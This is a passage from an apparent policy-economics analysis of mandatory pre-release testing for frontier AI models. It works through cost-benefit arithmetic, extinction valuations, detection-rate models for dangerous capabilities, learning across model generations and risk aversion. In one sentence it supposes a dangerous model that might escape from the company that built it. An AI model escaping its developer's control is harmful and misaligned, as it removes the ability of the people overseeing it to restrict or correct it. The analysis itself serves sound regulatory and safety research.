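By comparison, a 30-day rule covering ten models would cost $15.5 billion a year, about 0.05% of US GDP. If each of about 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, the rule would break even by reducing the yearly chance of extinction by one in 220,000. But Jones assumes that spending reduces the risk and doesn't examine how the money is spent. The result supports a large budget for measures that work, but someone still has to show that testing is one of them.

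The same figures also make a pass much less useful. Suppose 100 models over ten years share Jones's 1% risk equally, so that each has a prior of 0.01%. With a loss that large, a pass could justify release only if the test caught about 95% of dangerous models. If it caught 60%, as in the example, the government should restrict every model. That conclusion assumes that restriction works and costs only $20 billion, which is hard to defend for a model that might escape from the company that built it.

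Values of life estimated from very small risks are also unreliable at this scale. Applied to a 1% risk of death, the $10 million value implies that each person would pay $100,000, more than average yearly GDP per person. Jones finds that recommended spending is 40% of GDP under a shortcut that values every dollar given up at today's rate, but 15.8% under the full model, in which each additional dollar given up is a greater loss.

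Stix and colleagues put the cost of extinction at $543.5 trillion, the average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values a life at only $50,000. At $10 million each, eight billion lives would come to $80,000 trillion, nearly 150 times as much. An agency could get the answer it wanted by choosing between these figures, so it should report extinction separately instead of adding it to the total.

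### What testers learn for the next model

The price so far assumes that testing one model teaches testers nothing about the next. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, instead treat testing as a way to track how dangerous frontier models are becoming. Testers report the highest level of danger that any of their tests has detected, which is a lower limit on the true level. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate r, and the newest model is a distance d beyond some threshold, the chance that testers haven't noticed is:

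P(missed) = e^(−r·d)

If r is 0.5 per model generation, testers would miss a model one generation past the threshold 61% of the time, but a model three generations past it only 22% of the time. Testing every generation therefore limits how long a danger goes unnoticed. This works only if someone keeps writing harder tests, because r is zero at levels of danger that no test covers. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between tests close to what current models can do and tests for more severe dangers.

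Suppose that what testers learn from one model adds two percentage points to the sensitivity of the next model's test, and that half of this gain fades with each further model. The gains add up to four points, worth $0.31 billion, which would turn the 30-day rule's small loss into a net benefit of $0.29 billion. An agency that valued each model's test separately would leave out this gain. But testers might learn nearly as much from a 7-day test, so learning is a better argument for testing every model than for testing each one for longer.

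How quickly the gain fades is uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies a related question, when to pause AI development for safety research. Earlier research protects more of the models that follow, but more of its value fades before any given later model arrives. Waiting is better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have faded.

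### Deterrence and aversion to catastrophe

The calculation uses a prior of 2% with or without the rule. If deterrence lowered the prior to 1.9%, the 30-day rule would go from a loss of $0.01 billion to a net benefit of $0.21 billion. If the prior instead rose to 2.1%, the loss would grow to about $0.23 billion.

The calculation also assumes that society is risk neutral, the usual assumption under Circular A-4. If the government instead counted each dollar lost in a catastrophe as $1.50, the 30-day rule would have a net benefit of $0.79 billion. If it counted each dollar as $5, it should restrict the model even after a pass, so the test would be worth nothing. A government that weights catastrophic losses this heavily would need a more sensitive test to justify approving a release.
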